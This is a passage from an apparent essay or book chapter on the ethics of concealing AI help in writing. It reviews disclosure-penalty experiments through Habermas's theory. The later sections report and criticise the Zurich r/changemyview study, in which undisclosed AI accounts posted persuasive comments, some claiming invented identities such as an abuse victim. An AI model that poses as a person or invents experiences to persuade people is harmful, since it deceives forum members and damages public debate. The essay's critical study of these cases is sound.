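In research ethics, *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini, Gordijn and Kaebnick, 2025) argues that writers should decide whether to disclose AI help with their writing. This is easier to accept for a journal article, whose readers mainly want to know whether the results hold, than for an apology.

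### When everyone drafts with AI

If most people drafted their messages with AI and everyone knew it, Peter would no longer assume that Joan had thought of her best sentence herself. He would read it as people read the verse in a birthday card, and her silence about using AI would mislead him no more than a sender's silence about who wrote the verse. The objection is correct in that case, because the concealment argument depends on a message's wording being evidence that the sender thought of it.

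Zhu and Molnar found that recipients did not yet suspect AI by default, even though about 46% of participants said they had used it to write or edit a message to someone else in the previous two weeks. Participants who learned nothing about how Alex had written the email gave Alex a score of 0.43, practically the same as those who knew that Alex had written it alone. When the researchers said that the email might have come from either Alex or a chatbot, the score fell to 0.13. If participants were averaging the two possibilities, they put the chance of AI at only about 19%. Another explanation the researchers mention is that people would rather trust a cheat than accuse an innocent friend.

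These answers date from November 2024, and readers may have grown warier since. Even so, Joan can't excuse herself by pointing to what people in general do or suspect. She is writing to Peter, and if she knows he takes emails at face value, she knows her silence will mislead him.

Reaching a world in which silence misleads nobody would also have a downside. According to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), people might have to use ever warmer language to achieve the effect that plain words once had, while readers believed it less and less. Wojtowicz and DeDeo are a little more hopeful about some cases. If AI only halves the work of writing a good apology, people who care will still put more work into it than people who don't. If AI removes the work entirely, Peter would have to look for other evidence that Joan cares, such as whether she came to his desk.

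### Lifeworld and system

Most people would mind an AI-drafted email from their brother more than one from their electricity supplier. Habermas's social theory offers an explanation. He thinks modern societies hold together in two ways. In the lifeworld, which includes family life, friendship and civil society, people coordinate by reaching agreement. In what he calls the system, meaning the economy and the state bureaucracy, money and power coordinate people's actions without their having to agree. When frost ruins a coffee harvest, for example, the price goes up and people buy less coffee without anyone persuading them to.

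Habermas objects only when the system colonises the lifeworld. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of landlords who evict tenants without qualms because they see housing as purely a commercial transaction.

A customer who writes to a shop about a lost parcel wants a refund or a new parcel. She has a contract with the shop, and the refund doesn't depend on what the person who answers thinks of her. The wording of the reply is therefore hardly evidence of anything she needs to know, so the concealment argument fails at its first premise. Battisti similarly calls the relationship between clerk and customer primarily instrumental. Users of AI writing tools seem to share this view. According to research summarised by Farooq and colleagues, they consider the tools acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people they are close to.

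The contrast between lifeworld and system is too neat if it means that offices contain only strategic action. The sociologist Hans Joas objected that every sphere of action contains "a wealth of different types of action". Colleagues make friends, promise each other favours and hurt each other's feelings, while couples send each other shopping lists. A single message therefore often belongs partly to the system and partly to the lifeworld. Peter needs the figures by Friday to do his job, and it makes no difference to him who worded the sentence about them. The apology before it concerns how Joan regards him, even though both are at work.

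Wojtowicz and DeDeo think that the evidence in someone's words matters most when people have no reputation to rely on. Friends have known each other for years, but they still need this evidence in an apology, which comes just when one of them has damaged their reputation with the other. Friends care most about who chose the words, yet they are less likely than strangers to suspect AI use. Participants in Zhu and Molnar's study guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used AI to write or edit a message, but only 34% of the people close to them.

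### Notes, refunds, apologies and funerals

A colleague who admires meeting notes that AI tidied may come to believe that the note-taker can write clearly, which could be true, and that he wrote these notes clearly himself, which is false. She relies on the notes for accuracy, so the false belief does her no harm. But if she offers him the job of writing the annual report because of the notes, the belief matters, and he should tell her that AI tidied them. He could hardly say that the question had never come up, since her offer raises it.

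A shop might reply to the customer with the lost parcel, "I'm so sorry, I know how upsetting this is when it's a birthday present. I've refunded your £40." If the money arrives, she has everything she relied on, since she probably took the sympathy as politeness. Whether the law requires the shop to say that a machine wrote the reply is a separate question. But if the reply also includes "I've spoken to the depot myself" when nobody has, and she stops looking for the parcel, the shop has wronged her with an ordinary lie, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

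Joan has more than one honest option with Peter. If she sends only the plain apology and the promise for Friday, Peter won't draw any conclusions from what the chatbot contributed, and she has nothing to confess. If she wants to keep the sentence that affected him, she can mention that she had help, or she can write, "I hadn't realised until today that you ended up apologising for work that was mine." This tells him that the thought was new to her, which he would otherwise get wrong. He might still believe that she had it unprompted, but he would no longer believe that she had been picturing his afternoon since Tuesday. If he asks how it came to her, she should tell him.

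Concealment is most serious in the eulogy. A eulogy is supposed to describe what the speaker saw in the dead, and the daughter may reread it for years. But much depends on how the friend used the AI. If she typed in two pages of memories and the model put them in order, the daughter is mistaken only about who arranged them. If the friend typed in only a name and an age, the speech may describe a kitchen full of laughter that nobody remembers, and then she has told the mourners something she has no reason to believe.

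Sahebi and Montefiore think a friend's silence about using a model might be permissible, though still objectionable, if she was so overcome by grief that she couldn't have written anything in time for the funeral. Grief is a good reason to use the model but a weaker reason to hide it. She could tell the daughter beforehand that she couldn't find the words and had help, and few grieving people would hold that against her.

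## What experiments show about trust in the sender

Since 2019, researchers have told thousands of people that AI helped write a message and asked what they think of the sender. Most often, they think somewhat less of that person. This fall in trust or warmth is called the disclosure penalty. The friend who tells the daughter that she had help with the eulogy is therefore taking a small risk. The researchers weren't testing Habermas's conditions, but they asked whether a sender seemed honest, caring or reliable. The answers give some idea of how readers judge sincerity and accountability before they have seen how the sender behaves.

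### The Airbnb profiles

In 2019 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published an experiment with profiles from Airbnb, a website where people rent out rooms to travellers. They asked participants how trustworthy the hosts seemed. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, explain that people had written every one of the profiles, so only the participants' beliefs about AI could make the difference. According to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), participants who saw only profiles labelled as AI-generated trusted the hosts about as much as participants who saw only profiles labelled as human. Trust in the AI-labelled profiles fell when participants saw a mixture. Jakesch and colleagues named this the Replicant Effect. (Replicants are the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*, who are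 hard to tell from real ones.)

One explanation is that when every host uses AI, readers can't learn anything about a particular host from her use of it. When only some hosts use it, they may look as if they took less trouble than the rest. Most inboxes now mix AI-written and human-written messages, so the mixed condition is the one that matters for messages. The experiment also shows that the effect can be unfair, since the hosts who lost trust had done nothing different from the others.

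### Disclosure at work

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on people and organisations that disclosed using AI, including professors, supervisors, job applicants, designers and investment funds. In every experiment, people trusted them less than those who disclosed nothing. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, puts the number of participants at more than 5,000, but *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) puts it at more than 3,000. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed using AI.

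Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. Someone who has properly adopted a draft therefore can't fully restore trust by telling the recipient so. The proofreading result seems at odds with Glikson and Asscher's finding that people forgave an apology just as readily when AI had only corrected its spelling or grammar. Perhaps readers who are told of limited AI use suspect that there was more. In a study that Röttger and colleagues cite, Altay and Gilardi found that people distrusted news headlines labelled as AI-generated because they assumed AI had done everything.

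Schilke and Reimann attribute the fall in trust to a loss of legitimacy, meaning the sense that someone is doing something the way it ought to be done. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they examined what this consists of. They asked 94 people to imagine working for a warehouse company and showed them a notice dismissing a colleague. Half saw that the managing director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the rest saw an ordinary loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it. The difference is a little under half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread.

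With disclosure, participants also rated the director's way of working as less typical, and the director himself as less committed to his job and less authentic. Of these ratings, authenticity is closest to Habermas's sincerity claim, and commitment has something to do with accountability. Typicality has little to do with either, since a sender can do something unusual and still mean every word. If the ratings fell only because participants were surprised, the drop would be a weak reason to worry about AI-drafted messages, and it would fade as people got used to them.

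When Schilke and Reimann entered the ratings of typicality, commitment and authenticity into one analysis, typicality had almost no separate effect on trust. People seem to have noticed that the director was doing something odd and then doubted his commitment and authenticity. But the researchers varied only the disclosure, not the three perceptions, so they can't establish that one caused the next. With 94 participants, the size of the effect is also uncertain.

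### How much an apology counts as evidence

A reader who learns that AI helped with an apology could conclude that the sender is cold and calculating, or that the apology tells her less about him than she had thought, whether it had made him look good or bad. Pranav Khadpe, Kimi Wenzel and colleagues tested these two possibilities against each other in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, with two studies and 399 participants.

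In the first study, 119 people imagined planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John. The plan went down badly at a meeting, and John sent a text message that either apologised for his part or blamed the participant. For half the participants the message ended with a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of it. Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and how likely a cold person would be to do so. The researchers combined the two ratings into a signal-validity score:

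signal validity for warmth = p(warm) / [p(warm) + p(cold)]

Here p(warm) is the rating for a warm person and p(cold) the rating for a cold one. Ratings of 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one give a score of 6/8, or 0.75, so the message points towards warmth. Ratings of 5 for both give 0.5, so the message doesn't help to tell warm people from cold ones. A score below 0.5 points towards coldness.

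Without the label, the apology scored 0.75 on average and the blaming message 0.39. With the label, both scored 0.50. The apology's drop was statistically significant. The blaming message's rise was not significant on its own, but the analysis confirmed that the label affected the two kinds of message differently.

If the ratings were true probabilities, the score would be the chance that John is a warm person, as judged by a reader with no prior opinion of him. Peter already has an opinion of Joan. Suppose he thinks she is nine times as likely to be warm as cold, a 90% chance. An apology with a score of 0.75 is three times as likely to come from a warm person, so it raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1, or about 96%. An apology with a score of 0.5 leaves him at 90%. The label therefore lowers a stranger's confidence by 25 percentage points and Peter's by about 6. People's ratings on a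 nine-point scale are much cruder than this, but it seems right that one message changes the recipient's opinion less the better they know the sender. However, Joan is writing just after letting Peter down. If that has brought him back to even odds, his opinion of her depends on the apology as much as a stranger's would.

In the second study, 280 people rated John's warmth directly, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers added a message of thanks and a boast.

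| John's message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The first two differences are large and statistically significant, and the last two are small enough to be due to chance. This counts against the idea that people think badly of anyone who uses AI, because John would then have been rated less warm for the boast and the blame as well. The results give weaker support to the other half of the explanation, that AI help makes an unkind message look less unkind. The ratings moved that way in both studies, but never by enough to be sure. The label clearly brought the ratings of the messages closer together, with the gap between the apology and the blame shrinking from 1.75 points to about half a point.

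The researchers also asked the participants who had seen a label why they thought John had used AI. They sorted the 139 answers into five kinds of reason and counted 145 reasons, since a few people gave two. The most common was that he needed help finding the words (73), followed by that the subject was delicate (30), that he was short of time (22) and that he was lazy (11). Only nine reasons reflected badly on his feelings towards the participant, such as not really wanting to give his helper credit.

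So most recipients did not treat the AI's help as proof of bad faith. In Habermas's terms, they still accepted John's claim to be sorry, but with less confidence, because they had lost part of their evidence for it. Peter would probably react the same way if he found out about Joan's chatbot. He would realize that he knew less about her regret than he had thought, but he would not conclude that she had lied about it.

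The dismissal notice was not a warm message, yet people trusted the director less when ChatGPT had drafted it. This is compatible with the previous point because the two studies measured different things. Schilke and Reimann asked, among other questions, whether participants would let the director handle something critical to them without being able to monitor him. The answer depends on his competence as well as his kindness, and Khadpe and colleagues found that the label also lowered John's perceived competence, from 4.70 to 4.09, with no reliable difference between the four messages. AI help can therefore reduce trust in a sender even when the recipient does not doubt the sender's feelings.

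### Letters and encyclopedia entries

Readers' doubts depend on what they wanted from the text. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) asked 261 Japanese participants to read several kinds of writing, such as letters to friends, stories, diary entries and instructions for using equipment. Participants rated the author, were told that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, and rated the author again. The percentage was made up and ranged from 0 to 100. GPT-4o had written everything, apart from small corrections by a Japanese speaker.

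Ratings fell further as the percentage rose. On a trust scale with a range of 36 points, they fell about two points more for letters between people than for reference texts like an encyclopedia entry, and on a similar scale for caring, about three points more. But competence ratings fell nearly two points less for the letter writers.

Participants' comments followed the same pattern. Readers of reference texts wrote 39 times that they now doubted the author's credibility or expertise, compared with 7 times for readers of letters. Readers of letters objected 29 times that AI had no place in such writing, compared with 4 times for readers of reference texts. After learning that AI had contributed to a letter of encouragement, one reader wrote, "I just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice". Another began to question an apology after learning that AI had contributed a tenth of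 it.

These results fit Habermas's distinction between validity claims quite well. People read an encyclopedia entry for its truth, so AI use makes them wonder whether the author knows the subject and has checked the facts. They read a letter partly for what it shows about the writer, so AI use makes them wonder whether the writer cares.

The most common comment, made in 183 of 929 responses, was that the author had used AI in an acceptable, supporting role. About two-thirds of these responses concerned texts with an AI share below half. Readers who knew more about AI were also more tolerant. Participants in the 0% condition often thought better of the author once they believed that no AI was involved, although GPT-4o had written those texts too. The design may exaggerate these changes, because people who rate an author, learn one new fact and then rate the author again can easily guess that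 the researchers expect the fact to matter.

### When nobody mentions the AI

Experiments with labels show how people respond when they believe AI was involved, but most AI-drafted messages arrive unlabeled, and these experiments don't show how AI affects those. Joos and colleagues tested something closer to this in November 2026. They took six real LinkedIn posts, all written before 2020, and had two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma3:4b, refine each post following four different instructions. They then showed each of 214 LinkedIn users one original post and three refined ones, without saying that AI had edited any of them.

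On a five-point scale, participants rated the refined posts 0.016 points more trustworthy than the originals. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.093 to 0.125, so any true difference is probably no more than about an eighth of a point either way. When the researchers asked which posts were entirely human, participants were right 49% of the time, wrong 38% of the time and undecided otherwise. They recognised about two-thirds of the human posts but only 43% of the refined ones, because they tended to assume a person had written whatever they saw. Posts were slightly easier to recognise when the model had been told not to sound like AI. Participants recognised 45% of those posts, compared with 39% of the posts from the plain instruction to refine the text.

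This result applies to refining text, not to drafting it from a short note as Joan did, and participants had no relationship with the writers and couldn't see their names. But together with the trust game, in which readers sent slightly more money to writers AI had helped, it suggests that AI wording doesn't in itself reduce trust in the sender, although senders do lose trust when readers believe AI was involved.

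When the models were told to add an idea that the original post had not contained, participants trusted the resulting posts 0.23 points more than posts the models had only refined. This result should worry readers more than writers, because readers could not know that no author had checked the added ideas or agreed to answer for them.

Other experiments confirm that most people are poor at spotting AI text. Dibia summarises six experiments by Jakesch's group in 2023, in which about 4,600 participants identified AI-written profiles with 50% to 52% accuracy. In another study, training readers raised accuracy only to about 55%. People who use language models every day for their own writing are an exception and can recognise AI-written non-fiction quite reliably. Technical knowledge alone isn't enough, however. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, recruited 69 readers with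 a background in machine learning, more than 80% of whom held or were working towards a doctorate. These readers were confident in their guesses but couldn't reliably tell which research abstracts a model had written. Their beliefs about who had written an abstract still affected how clear and credible they found it. Overall, they gave the best ratings to abstracts that a person had written and a model had edited.

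### When people suspect a human

Readers are bad at recognising machine-generated text, so they sometimes suspect people who wrote every word themselves. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) analysed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations from a crisis helpline in India, held between June 2024 and March 2025. Trained human counsellors handled all of them without AI assistance. Using a language model, the researchers identified 1,157 conversations in which the client suspected that AI was involved. The share of such conversations rose from 0.8% in the first month to 2.6% in the last.

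Clients became suspicious most often when the counsellor didn't answer a question directly, but also when replies were repetitive, impersonal or long delayed. A counsellor handling several chats at once and working through standard safety questions can easily write like this. Some clients may also have been reacting to the automatic messages that open many of the helpline's conversations, although these are marked as automatic. In 250 conversations the client said plainly that they wanted a human, and in two they said they would prefer AI.

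In 975 conversations, the counsellor reassured the client. Afterwards, 55% of these clients were less suspicious and another 28% moved on. In the other 182 conversations, the counsellor steered back to the client's problem without answering, and more than half of those clients pressed the question, became frustrated or left. The counsellors chose how to reply, so the comparison doesn't prove that reassurance caused the better outcome. Clients who were already hostile may have been harder to reassure.

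Habermas thinks that a hearer who doubts someone's sincerity can equally doubt their assurances. On the helpline, a single line like "I assure you; this is not ai!" was often enough to reassure people, though any chatbot could have typed it. Perhaps people who badly need help would rather believe the answer. They may also notice whether they get an answer at all, since they expect an accountable person to answer a direct question.

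Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of bestselling books on Amazon and found that 4.4% suggested that AI might have written the book. Some reviewers had evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others called a book "AI-generated" when they meant that it was shallow and formulaic. According to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), people also rely on misleading clues such as wordiness and grammatical mistakes, and researchers did not yet know whether the resulting distrust falls more heavily on some social groups than others. People who write stiffly in a second language could be among those affected.

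### Live chats and close relationships

Most experiments on disclosure use imaginary people, and evidence from real exchanges is scarcer and more mixed. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Jess Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) put 219 pairs of people in a live chat and randomly chose who would see suggested replies from a Google system. Random assignment let the researchers separate the effect of using the suggestions from the effect of being the sort of person who uses them. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, reports that participants sometimes judged partners more harshly when they thought the partners were using AI. Under certain conditions, however, actual use made partners seem more cooperative and closer to each other. The pattern resembles the one on LinkedIn, but here the people were talking to each other.

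Hohenstein and Jung found in 2020 that when a conversation went badly, people put some of the blame on the AI and held their partner less responsible. They compared the AI to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. Khadpe and colleagues see this as a possible benefit, because a relationship may survive harsh words more easily if people can put part of the blame on a program. On Habermas's account it is also a loss. If Joan sends Peter a curt message and he blames the software, he excuses her from something she ought to answer for, and she may never learn that it hurt him.

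The most favourable reactions come from people talking about those close to them. For *From Content to Strategy* (2026), researchers interviewed people who had all used AI for advice on their own communication. Most saw it as a sign that the other person was working at the relationship when others sought such advice. Kelly almost cried when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her, because her mother was trying so hard to get closer. A few interviewees thought it insincere. One of them, Phoebe, saw AI as a shortcut and wanted people to get to know her through her own expressions.

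Everyone interviewed used AI this way, so they were probably more forgiving than most people. Kelly's mother had also asked for advice, which is different from sending a finished draft. But Kelly's reaction shows that AI help can count as evidence *for* a feeling. Whether it does seems to depend on what the recipient thinks the sender would have done without it. If Peter thinks Joan would otherwise have thought about his afternoon, the chatbot looks like a way of avoiding that. Kelly may have thought that her mother would otherwise have said nothing.

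Farooq and colleagues interviewed teachers and others in Pakistan, who thought about effort in a similar way. Several teachers in government schools refused to let AI mark quizzes even when an answer key left no room for error, because they expected pupils to look for signs that the teacher had put in the work. When the interviewers asked about telling pupils that AI had helped, participants took the disclosure to be about whether the teacher had reviewed the result. They were more concerned with this accountability than with where the words came from.

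### The incentive to stay silent

A sender who discloses an AI's help will probably lose some of the recipient's trust. If she says nothing, the recipient probably won't notice, and she loses none. But Schilke and Reimann found that if someone else exposes her, she loses more trust than she would have by disclosing.

*The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in an experiment with 1,500 people and public health messages. When the sender disclosed at the start that AI had generated a message, people found the message less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but the institution behind it kept its credibility. When people learned of the AI's role only afterwards, they considered the source considerably less trustworthy and less open. People who weren't told did not suspect AI.

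Suppose that Joan would lose an amount of trust *d* through disclosure and a larger amount *e* through exposure, and that the probability of exposure is *p*. If she cares only about what Peter thinks of her, silence is better as long as her expected loss from it, *p* × *e*, is smaller than *d*, which means that *p* is smaller than *d*/*e*. If she would lose one and a half times as much trust through exposure as through disclosure, silence is better unless the probability of exposure is above two in three. Readers guess at about chance level and usually assume a human author, so the probability of exposure for a single email is far lower than that.

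The risk that someone will discover a sender's hidden use of AI grows with every message. If the chance of exposure is 5% each time and Joan sends Peter twenty AI-assisted emails, the chance that he finds out at least once is about 64%. Colleagues and spouses can also find out in ways strangers can't, such as seeing the screen or noticing that someone who never writes "ever since" has started to. So the incentive to hide AI help is strongest between people who will exchange only a message or two, and weaker in long relationships. This is some comfort, because concealment does the most harm in long relationships, but senders who think about one email at a time may not notice how the risk adds up.

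The disclosure penalty therefore falls on someone who is honest about a chatbot helping with a letter, while someone who copied the whole letter from one and kept quiet usually avoids it. Schilke and Reimann warn in their 2026 article that this can encourage concealment. A sender who decides whether to disclose by asking what she can get away with has also begun to treat the recipient strategically, although she may be sincere in what she wrote.

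Schilke and Reimann write in an article for the University of Arizona that they don't know whether the penalty for disclosing AI use will fade as AI becomes more common and more reliable. The Airbnb experiment suggests that the penalty might fade if almost everyone used AI and everyone knew this. Disclosure would then not reduce trust, but readers would learn little from a warm letter, whether or not its sender disclosed using AI. Even now, some disclosures may reduce trust less than others. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, on AI in news writing, concludes that not every disclosure produces the dilemma and that readers differ in how much detail they want.

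### What the ratings leave out

Most participants in the label experiments imagined receiving a message from a fictional person. Schilke and Reimann say they measured trust in initial encounters with largely unknown people, and they leave open whether the results extend to established relationships. Khadpe and colleagues also point out that they recorded judgments, not behaviour. Someone who rates a sender a point less warm might still choose to spend time with them.

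The labels are artificial too. People don't usually end an apology with a notice that parts of it came from AI, and the notice itself might make a friend seem cold. The label also didn't say which parts came from AI, so a reader could picture John using it to fix a comma or to write the whole message, whereas a real sender could explain. The researchers kept the wording identical in both conditions to isolate the label's effect. This is good experimental practice, but outside the laboratory AI changes the wording, and the new wording may make the sender seem kinder or more confident than she is.

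In addition, a fall in trust is not always a penalty, since it can correct a reader's mistake. Every message in Khadpe and colleagues' studies came from ChatGPT, including those without a label, so the participants who saw no label and gave John 5.83 for his apology were mistaken about where his words came from. Those who gave him 4.75 had better information, and part of the difference may be credit that he hadn't earned. By contrast, the Airbnb hosts had written their own profiles and lost trust because a false label misled readers.

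Lost trust is also a poor measure of whether the sender wronged anyone. Trust falls when senders disclose that they used AI, even though they have hidden nothing. It stays the same when AI text goes unnoticed, which is when concealment can wrong the recipient. If Joan accepts Peter's compliment on a sentence the chatbot thought of and doesn't tell him so, his rating of her will go up.

The experiments support one step in the argument against concealment, the claim that recipients would judge the message differently if they knew AI had helped write it. They can't show whether those recipients would have a reasonable complaint, because people also lower their opinion of others for bad reasons. Suppose a dyslexic colleague tells Peter that she had AI proofread her apology, and he trusts her less, as Schilke and Reimann's results suggest he might. She means what she wrote, will answer for it,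 and has told him about the help, so she hasn't wronged him, and if anyone has been unfair, it is Peter.

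## Machine text in public debate and the rules on labelling it

Habermas's test of sincerity is to compare what a speaker does with what they said. People reading the comments under a news story can't do this, because they rarely know who wrote a comment and will probably never come across the writer again. Peter, by contrast, can correct an unfair opinion of a colleague because he will see how she behaves over the following months.

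This matters less when the comment is an argument. A reader can weigh the case against a new bypass whoever made it, as Markovits and Chrisman would have citizens do. But people also take things on trust in public debate, such as a stranger's account of being turned away from a hospital. They judge from comments how many others hold a view, too, and they judge wrongly if forty commenters are one person with forty accounts. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026) describes how European public broadcasters investigated at least 17.5 million comments on their Instagram and Facebook accounts and found hate speech spread by bots, covert political campaigns and commercial spam. One person can run forty accounts without a language model, but a model can word all forty comments differently.

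Who takes part also matters to Habermas's theory of democracy. He holds that laws are legitimate only if the people who must obey them can regard themselves as their authors, through debates and procedures open to everyone affected. Monti infers that disclosing AI authorship is most urgent in formal political procedures, where the speakers should largely be the people bound by the result. For example, a program that responds to a council's consultation on bus fares will not have to pay those fares. Becker (2026), in *Truth, text, and technology*, draws on other legal and cultural theory but also makes human authorship a condition of democratic institutions, and would confine language models to auxiliary tasks.

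A passenger who uses a chatbot to word her own complaint about the fares is a different case, because she will have to pay them. Monti thinks such help could let people who lack the education or confidence to write well join public debate. The threat to legitimacy comes from contributions that do not express any real person's view, and in 2025 a forum with almost four million users learned that it had hosted some.

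### The accounts on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a discussion group on Reddit, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards the successful commenter a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used the forum to test how well language models persuade people who don't know they are reading a model's words.

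According to their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In the first, the models received only the post. In the second, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last hundred posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a model they had trained further on comments that had earned deltas. The software generated sixteen replies to each post, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, usually after about fifteen minutes.

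Posters awarded deltas to 17% of the replies based on the post alone, 18% of the personalised ones and 9% of those from the specially trained model, compared with about 3% of ordinary users' direct replies. The comparison favours the models, since the human figure includes every careless reply, whereas each AI reply had been chosen over fifteen others. The researchers also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered, because the posts had since been deleted. A delta shows that a poster announced a change of mind, but not that it lasted. Still, the post-only and personalised replies also did better than those of almost all of the forum's most experienced members. Profiling the posters, probably the most intrusive part of the study, made no clear difference.

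Later research provides strong evidence that models can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people talked by text with a human or an AI without being told which.

The Zurich accounts also made false claims about who they were. The AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) reproduces a post in which the forum's moderators listed some of the claimed identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One comment described, in the first person, being abused at fifteen.

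Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators released. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the total as 1,783. About 43% of the comments Jaidka and Ahmed analysed contained a first-person identity claim, about 65% appealed to the writer's own experience, and fewer than 4% cited formal credentials. They used a language model to code the comments, and found no systematic errors when they checked a sample of its identity labels. Their category of identity claims includes a writer's profession, so the 43% does not show that hundreds of comments invented a trauma.

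### How the moderators and the university responded

The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025, after it had ended. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but argued that their research question was important enough to justify doing so. They also said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless.

The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They complained to the university, asked it to oppose publication, and told the forum's members on 26 April. They pointed out that OpenAI had recently studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone there. The researchers had also switched from the values-based arguments the ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting it again, and the moderators complained about this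 too.

The university's ethics commission had raised doubts beforehand. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the commission had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. 404 Media also quotes the instructions for the profiling model, which included the false statement that the Reddit users had given informed consent.

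After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. At first it defended publication, arguing that the study had produced important insights and the risks to users were minimal. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced legal demands. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers then apologised again and decided not to publish.

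### Which conditions the experiment broke

The researchers said that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". This is close to an admission of concealed strategic action, since they couldn't declare what they were doing and still achieve their aim. They hid the fact that no one held the views or had lived through the experiences in the comments. They didn't have to hide the aim of changing minds, because everyone who replies on r/changemyview is supposed to try to do that.

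The invented biographies broke the most conditions. "I was a patient there" was false, and the account offered it as evidence, so it failed as a claim to truth. It was also insincere, because nobody had the memories it expressed. The researchers read the comments to check for harm, but they can't be said to have adopted them, since that would mean being ready to defend the claims in them. If another user had asked which hospital it was, any answer would also have been invented.

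Comments without an invented biography are harder to judge. In one example from the draft, a poster proposed higher pay for teachers of shortage subjects, and the account replied that this would cause resentment between physics and English teachers. The poster could weigh that reason without knowing who gave it. Members of the forum already write under pseudonyms, and some surely make things up. It is not obvious what someone lost if a good argument changed their mind.

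Forum members were at least denied a choice, since they posted there relying on its rule against undisclosed AI. In Habermas's terms, the comments failed as claims to rightness, however good the arguments were. Pseudonyms don't weaken this complaint, because readers who can't check who a person is depend more on the assumption that the person is usually telling the truth. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, asked after the disclosure whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

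The researchers reported that no user had said they suspected the comments came from AI. However, Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Both may be right, because a platform can look for patterns in how accounts behave that someone reading a single comment could not notice.

### "I understand your perspective"

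Dönmez and Falenska (2025) used material from the same forum in *I understand your perspective*, a study that takes its vocabulary from Habermas. They examined whether models convey the same intentions as people who succeed in changing someone's view. They used classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text, to detect nine "social dimensions" in a text, including sharing knowledge, expressing trust, offering support and pointing out similarities.

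The human comments all dated from before 2016, so no language model could have written them. Dönmez and Falenska gave three models the original posts and told them they had one chance to change the poster's view. They posted none of the models' replies on the forum, which makes the design much more ethical than the Zurich one.

Human comments that earned deltas stood out for conveying knowledge and similarity, with odds 84% and 58% higher than those of other human comments. The models' odds of conveying knowledge and similarity were 47% and 39% lower than those of the successful human comments. Nearly everything the models wrote expressed trust, often in an opening such as "I understand your perspective". Trust was one of the rarest dimensions among the successful human comments.

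Dönmez and Falenska then showed crowdworkers 100 posts, each with a successful human reply and one from GPT-3.5, and asked which was more likely to change the poster's mind. The majority chose the model's reply in 83% of cases. They also agreed with 92 of the model's replies and 66 of the human ones. But the crowdworkers were guessing what would persuade the poster, whereas the human replies had actually done so. The three models are also several generations old, so newer models may not use the same phrases, though the Zurich results suggest that they are still persuasive.

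Dönmez and Falenska say they measured illocutionary intent and conclude that models can perform "nuanced communicative actions". Habermas would not have accepted this, because the classifiers detect only wording that usually accompanies trust, and a model can produce that wording without relying on anyone's judgment. The instruction to change the poster's view also gives the wording a strategic purpose. A salesman who opens every conversation with "I understand your perspective" does much the same thing, and customers learn to discount it.

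The study suggests that readers take certain phrases as signs of a wish to reach an understanding, even when nobody behind the text has that wish. A public forum therefore can't rely on its members' sense of tone to keep out machines that pose as people.

### A mediator that hid nothing

The Habermas Machine also produces persuasive text about politics, but its design does not depend on anyone mistaking it for a person. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Science* in October 2024. It takes the place of a mediator who listens to each side separately and then proposes wording that all might accept.

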